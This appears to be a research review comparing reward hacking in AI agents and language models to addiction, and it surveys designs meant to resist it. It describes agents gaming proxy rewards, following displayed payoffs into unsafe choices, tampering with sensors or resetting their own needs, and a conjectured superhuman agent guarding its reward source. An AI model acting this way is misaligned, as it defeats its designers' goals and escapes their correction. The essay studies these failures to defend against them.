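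MoneyWorld's training tasks had nothing to do with safety, but the trained models sometimes followed the display even when that meant making choices they would otherwise have avoided as unsafe. When the display was hidden, they went back to the safe choices. Che and Wu found the same pattern in models of different sizes and families.

These results don't refute Turner's objection, since the models might be pursuing the number on the display and not the reward itself. But the difference may not matter much to a company that gives an agent a sales dashboard.

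*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a more limited effect in a different setting. After reinforcement learning, a model could sometimes find new ways to hack its reward in unfamiliar environments, but its behaviour did not become more broadly misaligned. The model seemed to generalise little beyond seeking success or reward when this was fairly easy. Both findings could be right, because a visible payoff makes reward very easy to find. Outside an artificial environment like MoneyWorld, a display would also compete with many other things an agent has learned to respond to.

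### Images made to be preferred

The self-grading models in Africa and Ting's experiment produced their own reward, while Che and Wu's models followed a number that someone else displayed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) instead looked for inputs that models would prefer to anything else, and called them "euphorics" or "AI drugs".

The researchers first asked a model to choose between many pairs of experiences, such as helping a user with one task or another, and used its choices to score each experience. They then created images to score as high as possible, starting with random coloured dots and repeatedly adjusting each pixel slightly in whichever direction raised the score. The finished images still look like noise to people, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby.

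*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that one image's score rose from about −2 to 4.5 over 500 adjustments, passing that of the best natural image after about 75. When models ranked the euphoric images alongside 644 written descriptions, the images ranked above at least 97% of the descriptions, including those of a cure for cancer and an end to world hunger.

The main evidence for "addiction" comes from an experiment in which a model repeatedly chose among four options without knowing what they led to. One showed it a euphoric image, two showed natural images that it liked or disliked, and one showed an image designed to have the lowest possible score. The model had to try every option in the first four rounds and could then choose freely. A model choosing at random would pick the euphoric option 25% of the time. Over 100 rounds, according to the same summary,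 the three models tested chose it much more often:

| Model | Choices of the euphoric option |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |

The experiment mainly shows that the models could find the option they preferred and return to it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter describes this as "addiction-like behavior" with strong and repetitive drug-seeking, but a person who chooses the same flavour of ice cream 82 times out of 100 isn't necessarily addicted to it, especially if the other flavours include one they hate. The models also had no other task to neglect and faced no penalty for choosing the image.

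Language models also tend to continue patterns in their context, so seeing their earlier choices may have made the models more likely to repeat those choices. This wouldn't explain why they settled on the euphoric option, but it could make a mild preference look like a strong one.

Some of the Center's other tests did involve a sacrifice, though only an imaginary one. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to write euphoric text, such as a description of warm sunlight, children's laughter and freshly baked bread. In contrived choices, models preferred such text to saving a human life. This result is hard to interpret, because a model may treat an imaginary life and an imaginary sunny afternoon as two pieces of text to rate.

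### Do the images give models pleasure?

The Center's researchers say that today's AI systems are not necessarily conscious, but argue that the preferences reflect something more than mimicry, which they call functional wellbeing. Their argument is that they optimised the images only for the models' choices between pairs, yet the images also changed how the models described their own state and the tone of their writing. This should not have happened if the three were unrelated. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the models' average rating of their own wellbeing rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more positive. Their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed, so the images had not simply confused them.

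A model's choices, reported mood and writing could all change together without a separate state of pleasure. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network detect something that isn't there. If a model detects kittens and laughing babies in the noise, it may choose the image, report a good mood and write cheerfully for the same reason that it would after being shown a real picture of kittens. The measures would then change together because they all depend on what the model detects in the image.

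The euphoric images scored higher than any natural image, including natural images of pleasant things, so the model's description of their content can't fully explain the scores. But the high scores don't settle whether the model experienced anything, because optimisation will find extreme inputs for almost any score. An image optimised to look like a panda might get a higher panda score from the model than any photograph does, and nobody would take that as evidence of an unusually intense experience.

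The images also have little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* contrasts them with images designed to fool image classifiers, which often work on several classifiers, and suggests that the euphoric images exploit each model's internal preferences. They could equally well exploit quirks in how each model processes images. Either way, the comparison with drugs is loose, because cocaine raises dopamine in rats, mice and people alike. An electrode, which researchers have to place in each animal separately, might be a closer comparison.

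Another difficulty is that developers train models to respond in certain ways. Gioino (2026) explains in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that a model trained to sound grateful when someone thanks it may just be good at sounding grateful. Richard Ren, one of the Center's researchers, replied that models also show tendencies that, as far as he knows, no lab trains into them, such as preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. This shows that not all of a model's preferences come from deliberate training, but the others may still be imitation, because people have the same tendency and models learn from what people write.

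Some of the scores look like products of training. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored attempts to get around its safety rules at −1.63 and conversations with a user in crisis at −1.34. The researchers suggest that safety training may have changed how the model rates such experiences. If so, the scores may partly measure what its developers wanted it to avoid.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it is unclear whether models express feelings of their own or play a character, representing what a helpful assistant would feel. He recommends taking functional wellbeing seriously but not literally. By contrast, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call AI welfare "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without concern for whether it is true.

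Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, think that researchers can study these states without first deciding whether models feel anything. They define functional welfare as the welfare-like behaviours and dispositions that vary with a model's sense of how well it is doing at its goals. To show that a model is in such a state, they propose checking whether:

- several different measures agree
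- the state predicts behaviour outside the situation that caused it
- a model trained to have a different level of welfare still differs from the original when both have the same conversation history

The euphoric images do reasonably well on the first test, although all the measures may depend on what the model sees. Passing the second test would require evidence that a model behaves differently on an unrelated task after seeing an image. It is also unclear how the images relate to the definition, since nothing about them indicates that a model is succeeding at anything.

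In their own experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues used a more ordinary input: they repeatedly told Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong, without altering its internal activity. The model showed more frustration on several measures and became more likely to break rules. The rate at which it looked at an answer key, for example, rose by 38 percentage points. They call these results preliminary. In the other work they surveyed, naturally arising states were weaker than those researchers induced by directly altering a model's activity. An image optimised pixel by pixel is also a highly artificial input, so its effects may provide little evidence about a model's state in normal use.

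### Stimulation, learning and cost

The four lines of research differ in whether the agent responds to sensory input, whether it learns the behaviour, and whether it continues it despite negative consequences.

| Experiment | Sensory input | Learning | Cost of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | None beyond the game itself | Training with reward | A lower total score, partly because the drug makes the game harder |
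| Slot machine | Text only | None beyond the current game | Loss of simulated money |
| Reward-channel addiction | A displayed payoff | Training with reward | Failure at the assigned task |
| Euphoric images | Images | Learning within the experiment | None in the four-option test |

The euphoric images are the only clear case of sensory stimulation, but they aren't a case of capture by stimulation as defined here. Nobody trained the models to maximise a reward that the images could raise, so there was no proxy reward to hack. To test for capture, researchers could offer a model euphoric images as an alternative to a rewarded task. If the model kept choosing the images over the task, this would at least show that the images can compete with a goal. If the researchers also used the model's own preference scores as a training reward, the images would be an obvious way to hack that reward.

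Reward-channel addiction is closest to capture, because the models learned to pursue a signal at the expense of their task. But the models did not produce the signal, and it attracted them because it indicated a payoff. A useful control would be a display that flashed or changed colours without showing a payoff. If models ignored it, their behaviour would resemble employees chasing a bonus more than mice pressing levers for flashing lights.

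The slot machine is the clearest example of an agent continuing despite losses, but each game was short and the agent had no memory of the previous one. The mice in Pascoli and colleagues' experiment still pressed the lever a month after their last session, even though pressing it no longer stimulated their dopamine neurons. A comparable test would continue training Che and Wu's models with a display that no longer affected the reward, and measure how long they kept following the display.

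## How far the parallel with addiction holds

The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) compares the boat that circled in CoastRunners to the stereotypical drug addict, since both get stuck in a loop of seeking reward at the cost of other goals. As an argument, the comparison has five premises:

1. Animals evolved rewards that stand in for survival and reproduction, much as designers give agents proxy rewards.
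2. Addiction and capture by stimulation distort the same variable in the learning process.
3. Both begin when the individual comes across the stimulus.
4. Both then follow a similar course.
5. In both, the individual does what its reward asks for.

If all five were true, we could expect many findings about addiction to apply to artificial agents. The first holds up fairly well, but each of the others fails in some important cases.

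### Did animals evolve proxy rewards?

Reproductive success comes too late and too rarely for an animal to learn much from it. Animals learn instead from things like food and pain, which mattered for their ancestors' survival. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, formalised this idea by separating an agent's reward from its fitness, a score for its whole life. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

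r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's life history when it learns from the reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might be in.

In one simulation, agents lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness rose by 1 for each step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Simply rewarding agents for not being hungry worked very badly. The best function also penalised thirst, giving a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Other functions rewarded agents so much for not being thirsty that they didn't eat often enough.

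Another simulation produced something like curiosity. Agents could open boxes, but the boxes contained no food until halfway through the agents' lives. The best of 54,000 reward functions still encouraged opening them, so the agents were ready when food appeared. Singh, Lewis and colleagues report in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that some other functions kept the boxes open even more often, but the agents ate less.

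These simulations show that a proxy can be a better reward than the goal itself, but that an agent can end up pursuing the proxy instead of the goal if the proxy is weighted wrongly. The researchers found the best rewards by searching through thousands of candidates, and evolution may not find them. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that evolved rewards keep changing, with no clear end point. *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects the idea that evolution maximises any single reward, partly because most genetic variation makes little difference to fitness. Neither point undermines the premise, which only requires that animals' rewards usually went along with survival and reproduction.

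Homeostatic theories also depend on this premise. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that these theories rely on evolution to explain where the set points come from.

There is also evidence that animals evolved to find exploration rewarding in itself. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats, under certain conditions, explored unfamiliar places instead of eating. Children start exploring soon after birth, before they could have learned that it leads to food or comfort.

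### Supernormal stimuli

Gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In 1950, the biologists Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks pecked even more at a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip. According to the Peninsula Clarion, an Alaskan newspaper, the rod received 26% more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen called such exaggerated stimuli "supernormal".

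*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes two ways these preferences might arise. Choosing slightly exaggerated stimuli may benefit animals in nature, where extreme ones are too rare for the preference to do much harm. Or a stimulus may happen to exploit a bias in the animal's senses. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a crouching chick sees its parent's bill from below, which makes the red spot look longer. In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) found little support for this. She found some evidence that the rod appeals to chicks' food preferences, but couldn't rule out that their response to it is a by-product of their nervous system.

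Exaggerating a stimulus doesn't always strengthen the response, either. Cuckoo chicks are a standard example of a supernormal stimulus because their intense begging can get other birds to feed them. But in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played cuckoo begging calls to barn swallows. The swallows did not bring more food, and the males brought less.

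Supernormal stimuli show that an exaggerated cue can stop being a good guide, but they are weaker evidence for a parallel with addiction. Chicks peck at the rod without having learned to, and Ross-Smith found that they quickly adjust their pecking with experience. Addictive behaviour, by contrast, is learned and persists despite bad experiences.

### Whose goal does addiction defeat?

Reward hacking defeats an intended goal, but animals evolved without one. One substitute for such a goal is the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines a mismatch as a change in the environment that reduces or removes a trait's ability to have this effect.

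A housecat may learn to shake hands for a treat. Cofnas argues that the cat's learning mechanism evolved to connect hunting with eating, and so is not doing what natural selection favoured it for. But if we say that the mechanism evolved to get food, the handshake is a success. A designer can settle this kind of question by explaining what they wanted, but evolution has no designer who could do so.

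A mismatch is also not always bad for the animal. Cofnas notes that mice are better off in a place without cats, even though their ability to escape from cats is useless there. Similarly, contraception stops sex from leading to reproduction, but nobody would call a couple addicted for using it. We worry about addiction mainly because it damages people's health, relationships and plans. An addicted person therefore fails by their own standards, whereas an agent watching a noisy TV fails to do what its designer wanted.

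### Which variable does the stimulus change?

An agent turns observations into rewards, rewards into prediction errors, and errors into values that guide its choices. Stimulation can interfere at any of these stages:

| Case | What the stimulus changes | What still works normally |
|---|---|---|
| Curious agent with a noisy TV | The intrinsic reward, through real but unpredictable input | Sensors, reward function and learning |
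| Agent that covers its camera or fakes its view with a delusion box | The observation | Reward function and learning |
| Agent that resets its internal needs | The need levels that the reward function reads | Reward function and learning |
| Agent that sets its own reward | The reward | Observations and learning |
| "Drug" in the game of Snake | Nothing, as it is just a larger ordinary reward | Everything |
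| Drug in Redish's model | The prediction error | Observations and ordinary rewards |
| Drug in the incentive-sensitisation theory | How strongly cues trigger wanting | Liking |
| Drug in the homeostatic model | An internal quantity, and later its set point | Learning |

The last three rows give competing accounts of what a drug does, so even for cocaine it is uncertain which variable matters most. None of the artificial agents in the table closely matches Redish's model. A close match would need a fault in the code that calculates the prediction error.

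Each kind of interference can end with the agent overvaluing whatever leads to the stimulus, so the variable arguably doesn't matter for explaining how the behaviour starts, but the differences become important later.

Suppose an agent has learned to press a lever, and the lever then stops producing anything. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded press lowers the lever's value by 10%. If the lever used to bring an ordinary reward of 1, its value falls below that of an alternative worth 0.5 after 7 presses. In Redish's simulations, a drug with the same ordinary reward has a value of 3.41 after 1,000 uses. That value would take 19 unrewarded presses to fall below 0.5, even if the drug no longer affected the prediction error. The drug-taking agent would therefore be slower to give up, although its ordinary reward had been no larger.

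### Exposure and foresight

An agent that learns only from experience has to come across a stimulus before it can learn to seek it, but exploration makes this likely. If an agent has ten buttons, one of which produces the stimulus, and it presses a random button on 5% of steps, it will press that one by chance on 0.5% of steps. It then has a more than 99% chance of finding the stimulus within 1,000 steps. Designers also often train an agent on many copies of a game at once, so what it learns in one copy affects how it acts in all of them. People, by contrast, can decide never to try heroin, and one person's drug use doesn't directly train everyone else.

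Agents that plan may not need exposure to a stimulus before they seek it, because they can predict its effects. People can also predict a drug's effects, but this often leads them to avoid it, whereas the chess agent described by Everitt and Hutter uses its predictions to find a way to tamper with its sensors.

One reason is that drugs have harmful aftereffects. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 10 today and −1 on each of the next 100 days. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the later losses add up to only about 9, so a reward maximiser would take it. With a discount factor of 0.99, they add up to about 63, and it would refuse. Foresight can therefore protect a reward maximiser from a drug with bad enough aftereffects, but not from a delusion box that provides the maximum reward forever.

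Many people would refuse even a harmless drug that made them permanently content because, like the chess agent that scores the board itself, they care about other things. If Turner is right that trained agents need not pursue reward, some might pass up easy reward for the same reason.

### Tolerance, withdrawal and craving

People who use a drug regularly may need larger doses for the same effect, feel ill when they stop, and crave the drug long afterwards. Most artificial agents have nothing similar. A noisy TV, for instance, never becomes less rewarding to an agent that seeks prediction errors. If the TV is switched off, the agent loses that reward but is no worse off than before it found the TV.

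A novelty bonus shrinks with repetition, but this is closer to boredom than to tolerance, because seeing many pictures doesn't reduce the agent's other rewards.

Something more like tolerance and withdrawal could occur in an agent that compares each reward with its recent average. Some learning methods do this instead of discounting:

δ = r − r̄ + V(next) − V(now)

Here r̄ is the agent's running estimate of its average reward per step. Suppose a stimulus provides 10 per step and the task provides 1. After a long time with the stimulus, r̄ is close to 10, so r − r̄ is about 0 and the stimulus no longer registers as better than average. If someone then removes it, r − r̄ for the task is 1 − 10, or −9. If r̄ moves 1% of the way towards each new reward, the difference is still about −3.3 after 100 steps. Meanwhile, the agent may unlearn useful behaviour because the task's reward is so far below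 r̄. A homeostatic agent whose set point rises with use could have similar problems.

The closest thing to craving in an ordinary agent is the value it gives to a cue. Singh and colleagues see a close parallel between incentive salience and the way value rises from one state to the next. But an ordinary agent has no urge separate from its decision, so it can't crave something while trying to resist it. A designer could bring the agent closer to craving by adding a factor like κ, which would suddenly make a cue more attractive without new learning. The agent would also need a separate process that could overrule the attraction.

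Wanting without liking also requires two quantities, one that guides choices and another that measures how good the outcome was. An ordinary agent has both, the value estimate V and the reward r, but learning keeps correcting V to match the rewards received. When a reward shrinks, V is too high for a while and then falls. In Redish's model the mismatch can persist, although treating r as a measure of pleasure is an extra assumption.

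The image of a blissful addict could also lead people to underestimate a reward-hacking agent. The Next Web cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that a superhuman agent in control of its own reward might use all its abilities to protect the source of that reward.

### Flawed rewards and flawed learning

The boat in CoastRunners got more reward by circling than it would have by finishing the race. An agent in front of a noisy TV may also be following the best policy for its reward. In such cases the reward is flawed, and a better learning algorithm would only make the agent better at exploiting it.

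Redish's model describes a different failure, in which the reward function ranks the options correctly but the agent learns the wrong values. Suppose an agent can choose between the drug from his simulations, with an ordinary reward of 1, and an alternative with a reward of 2. After 1,000 uses, the agent overvalues the drug enough to choose it, and gets half the reward it could have had. Behzadan and colleagues also described flawed learning when they suggested that more exploration would help the Snake agents.

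Researchers can tell these failures apart by comparing the reward an agent collects with the most it could have collected. This is much harder with people, because nobody can look up a person's reward function. Someone who keeps taking a drug while saying they want to stop might have learned the wrong values, or might be maximising a reward that conflicts with what they care about.

A reward isn't flawed just because it differs from the goal. The thirst penalty in the grid wasn't directly connected to fitness, but it helped agents eat more. Whether a reward works depends partly on how the agent learns and on its environment.

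### Should researchers treat these failures as disorders?

Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, propose regarding harmful behaviour in AI systems as psychological disorders. They expect advanced systems to become too complex for formal analysis, and point out that psychologists and psychiatrists already study minds that complex. They want researchers to build mathematical models of AI disorders and a catalogue of symptoms like the one psychiatrists use. To diagnose a system, researchers could question it or examine its internal activity, much as doctors interview patients and scan their brains.

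Treatment would be useful when resetting an agent would destroy valuable skills. Behzadan and colleagues suggest retraining the agent in controlled situations, which they compare to behavioural therapy, or adjusting its reward signal from outside, which they compare to medication. They warn that removing harmful experiences from an agent's memory could make its behaviour worse.

The best argument for comparing reward hacking with addiction doesn't require machines to have feelings. Some models of the brain and some artificial agents use the same learning equations, so it makes sense to look in one for problems found in the other. Addiction research also suggests experiments. For example, mice that accepted shocks to stimulate their dopamine neurons were no more willing to work for the stimulation than other mice. Researchers studying an agent captured by a stimulus could likewise test separately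 how much effort it will spend on the stimulus and how much punishment it will accept. Results that differed from those in mice would help to show where the comparison fails.

The case against calling reward hacking a disorder is that a disorder is something wrong with the patient. The 2018 paper uses the American Psychiatric Association's definition, which mentions "distress, disability, increased risk of death, or significant loss of autonomy". An agent watching a noisy TV may have none of these. Its abilities are intact and it is pursuing its objective successfully, but its designer chose the wrong objective. Behzadan and colleagues also count behaviour that harms the environment or society, but a definition that broad would make almost any dangerous software bug a mental disorder.

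Anthropomorphism can also lead to the wrong remedy. If someone "treats" the TV-watching agent by retraining it in rooms without televisions but leaves its reward the same, it will probably get stuck again the next time it finds one. Changing the reward would help, but a programmer could work that out without diagnosing addiction. In an agent with Redish's surge, the drug's value would keep rising even if its ordinary reward were removed, because the surge acts directly on the prediction error.

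These objections count more against diagnosing machines with addiction than against drawing hypotheses from addiction research. Those hypotheses may be most useful when researchers know which variable a stimulus changes. Language models are a harder case, because a resemblance to addiction that comes from imitating people is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

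## Designing rewards that stimulation cannot easily capture

Retraining is unlikely to help while the reward still favours the stimulus, so researchers have tried changing the reward or how the agent learns from it. Rewarding learning progress helps with random input, but an agent may also fake its input, alter its reward or repeat one rewarded action forever.

### A reward that runs out

One defence is a reward that stops when the agent has had enough. The homeostatic account of addiction relies on such a reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines it as the reduction of a "drive", which combines all of an animal's unmet needs, and proves that seeking it is equivalent to keeping the body's internal state stable.

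Metoyer gave artificial agents a version with three needs. Each need is a number between 0 and 1, the drive D is the sum of their squares, and the reward for a step is

r = D(now) − D(next)

All three needs start at 0.5, so the starting drive is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every drive between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last drive can't be negative, so the total reward can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75. The agent can't get past this limit by letting a need grow back, because it loses as much reward while the need grows as it gains by relieving it. The limit also holds with discounting, because each later drive is subtracted one step before it is added, so the loss counts slightly more than the gain.

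A homeostatic agent can never get more than 0.75 from relieving its needs, whereas an agent rewarded for prediction errors can collect reward from a noisy TV indefinitely. This cap seems to make cheating pointless, since the homeostatic agent should do the task if it is worth more than 0.75.

### A button that resets the needs

Metoyer tested this in DoorKey, a small grid in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned between 0.1 and 1, depending on the agent's speed. The agent also had three needs, which were to see new views, pick things up, and open or close doors. In most runs, these needs grew a little at every step. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. In some runs, an action that normally does nothing reset all three needs to zero.

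Without this button, 71 of 80 agents learned to solve the task, compared with 2 of 80 when it was present. In a second task that also involved a key and a locked door, all 20 agents succeeded without the button and none succeeded with it.

Solving the task would have earned more reward than this outcome, but the agents failed to learn to do it. Metoyer calculated the discounted return from following the shortest solution to each of 200 DoorKey layouts, with one or two button presses along the way. The return was at least 1.46 on every layout, while an agent that never reaches the goal can get at most 0.75. The best policy is to press once or twice and still solve the task. The trained agents got about 0.7, less than half of what was available.

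The trained agents also didn't press the button compulsively, so a rat that presses a pedal thousands of times an hour is a poor comparison. Depending on the settings, they pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, while an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14%. Their choices as a whole remained close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

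Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it already gets nearly all of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. Reaching the goal is worth more but happens rarely, and the frequent small rewards from pressing may keep the agent from learning to seek it. The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, usually early on. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it, so the button can't have made most of them lose the skill.

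The homeostatic reward helped when there was no button. In one setting, all 20 agents with this reward solved the task, compared with 11 of 20 that had only the task reward. When the button was added, only 1 of 20 agents with the homeostatic reward solved it. Even without the button, agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast as those whose needs did. The benefit therefore seems to have come from rewarding the agent once for picking up the key and once for opening the door, which a designer could do without modelling needs.

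Some agents misused the reward even without a button. When a need took only 30 steps to grow from 0 to 1, 18 of 20 agents ended up repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up, but none did when it took 160 steps. This habit lost them reward, because the other two needs stayed high. It disappeared when Metoyer turned off a setting that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience. Agents given a fixed, uncapped bonus for each pick-up or door change still repeated the rewarded events in all 20 runs, at about 297 pick-ups per episode. The cap offers some protection against repetition, though less than one might expect from the proof.

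### Putting a price on the button

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed cost from the agent's reward for each press:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. Agents with a penalty of 0.01 kept pressing and failed. At 0.1 they all succeeded, although they learned more slowly than agents with no button. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 would succeed at 0.1. Nobody has tested the penalties in between, so it isn't clear whether agents start to succeed at the penalty where the best policy stops pressing.

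A designer can only penalize an action they know about, and they may be able to remove such an action instead. Penalties are more useful for actions that are sometimes legitimate. A cleaning robot may need to recalibrate its dirt sensor, for example, but shouldn't do so every minute.

The study also covers only two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, with the button available at every step. Metoyer never varied the setting that encourages the agent to act randomly, which could matter a lot because the agents stayed nearly random. The best policy was calculated after the experiments and assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it. A different algorithm might learn to press the button once and then go to the goal.

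### Returns that diminish with repetition

Metoyer's agents neither gained nor lost anything by relieving a need that was already at zero. But for many real goals, too much is as bad as too little. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2025) proposes a set of small grid environments that emphasise homeostatic and other bounded goals. Agents with such goals may have less reason to take extreme actions. These environments could also test whether an agent stops when it has enough, which a score that only goes up would not show.

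Henry (2025) proposes hormetic alignment, which builds the harm of repetition into the reward. The name comes from hormesis, in which a small dose of something is beneficial and a large one harmful. As in opponent-process theory, each repetition of a behaviour brings a brief benefit and then a weaker but longer-lasting harm. If the repetitions come too close together, the harms accumulate.

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all the matter in the universe into paperclips because it was told to make them. Suppose the first paperclip is worth 9 to an office, the second 7, the third 5, and so on. The fifth is worth 1 and the sixth −1, so the agent should stop at five, with a total of 25. Making ten would bring the total back to 0. In Henry's simulation of a single batch, the total was also highest at five paperclips and reached zero at about twelve.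 If the agent spreads its work out, the harmful effects have time to fade. For continuous production, the best rate was about 0.9 paperclips an hour, and anything above about 1.5 an hour did more harm than good.

Henry presents this method as a solution to the paperclip problem. In the simulation, the curve peaks at five paperclips, the number the office needs, because Henry adjusted a parameter to put the peak there. Someone who already knows the right number could just tell the agent to stop at five. The method would be more useful if it could find sensible limits for behaviours that nobody has considered. Henry suggests estimating these limits from similar behaviours, and asking a person when no similar behaviours exist, but has not trained an agent this way.

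An agent might also get around the limit by making each paperclip slightly different, so that each counts as a new behaviour. Henry acknowledges that the system may have trouble telling nearly identical behaviours apart. The drawbacks also come later than the benefits, so an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead will underestimate them.

Unlike homeostatic reward, this design limits the rate of reward but not the total. An agent that changed the channel on a noisy TV at the ideal rate could keep earning reward forever. Such a limit might be acceptable for a harmless activity that the designer wants to ration. In earlier work, Henry and colleagues applied the idea to recommendation systems, using a filter that shows people less of certain content when they have recently seen a lot of it. They have tested the filter only in simulations.

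### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Kakade and Dayan borrowed their shaping bonus from Ng, Harada and Russell, who designed it for artificial agents. The number φ is a state's "potential", which might measure how close the state is to the goal. With discounting, the agent receives its usual reward at each step plus

F = γφ(next) − φ(now)

Suppose a robot can go round a loop of three squares, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 1 and 2, and γ is 0.9:

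| Move | Shaping reward | Value at the start of the lap |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.72 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.62 |
| Whole lap | | 0 |

The robot gains nothing by going in circles. If the designer had given it a reward of 1 for each move towards C and nothing for moving away, each lap would have been worth 1 + 0.9, or 1.9, and the robot might have circled forever. Ng, Harada and Russell mention a simulated cyclist that rode in circles for this reason.

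The same cancellation happens along any path. Every potential except the starting one is added to the return once and subtracted once in equal amounts, so over an endless run the shaping rewards add up to −φ(start), whatever the agent does. Adding the same number to every policy's return can't change which policy is best. If the run ends, the final state must have a potential of 0. Otherwise, the agent could increase its return by finishing in a state with a high potential.

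This also protects the bonus against faked input. Suppose covering the camera raises the potential from 0 to 10. The agent first gets 0.9 × 10, or 9. On every later step with the camera covered, it gets 0.9 × 10 − 10, or −1, and these losses have a discounted total of −9, which cancels the gain. However, the protection only applies to the bonus. If a dark camera also makes the task look finished, the agent can still collect the task reward by covering it. The formula also gives no protection against an agent that can overwrite the reward itself.

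Homeostatic reward is almost a shaping reward. If the potential is minus the drive, the shaping formula gives D(now) − γD(next), while Metoyer used D(now) − D(next). With γ at 0.99, Metoyer's version adds a penalty of 1% of the remaining drive at each step. This similarity helps explain why the button hardly affected the best policy. In the simplified grid, using it added only 0.01 to 0.05 to the best possible return. The agents failed anyway, and agents trained with shaping could fail too, because shaping's guarantee also covers only the best policy. Repeating the experiment with the exact shaping formula would show how serious this problem is.

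Curiosity bonuses don't fit the original formula, because the novelty of a state changes as the agent revisits it. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time, as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the potential it had when the agent arrived. More recent methods start from an arbitrary bonus and cancel it with a penalty later in the episode. Because of discounting, the penalty has to be larger than the bonus. With γ at 0.99, canceling a bonus of 1 takes a penalty of about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 620 after 640 steps.

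In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2025) tested a correction of this general kind, called reward matching, on curious agents in grids that included DoorKey. Metoyer reports that it reduced some reward hacking. But it is hard for the agent to learn that the immediate bonus for looking at something new is tied to a penalty that arrives much later. Until the agent learns this, the stimulus will still look attractive.

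### Treating rewards as evidence

Other designs are for agents that can interfere with their own feedback. In value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, the agent uses the reward it observes as evidence about what its designer wants, and tries to achieve that rather than maximise the reward.

This isn't enough by itself, because an agent can tamper with evidence. Suppose a chess agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It believes there is a 2/3 chance that its designer values a loss at −1 and a 1/3 chance that the designer values it at +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent could lose on purpose and fix its sensor to report a reward of 1. It would take a reward of 1 for a loss as proof that the designer likes losing, and conclude that it had done well. Everitt and Hutter proved that without further restrictions, such an agent values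 its actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

They therefore allow only actions that pass a test. The agent predicts the reward in each outcome in two ways, first using its knowledge of the world, including its sensors, and then using only its beliefs about the designer's values. An action passes if the two predictions agree in every outcome it might lead to. If the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty from its knowledge of the sensor, but with a probability of only 1/3 from its beliefs about the designer, so the action fails. Without the fake evidence, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

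For actions that pass, the agent's expected beliefs about the designer after seeing the reward are the same as its beliefs beforehand. It can still learn from what it sees, just as someone can learn whether there is milk in the fridge by looking. But it can't plan to end up with a more convenient belief. The value of an action a then reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

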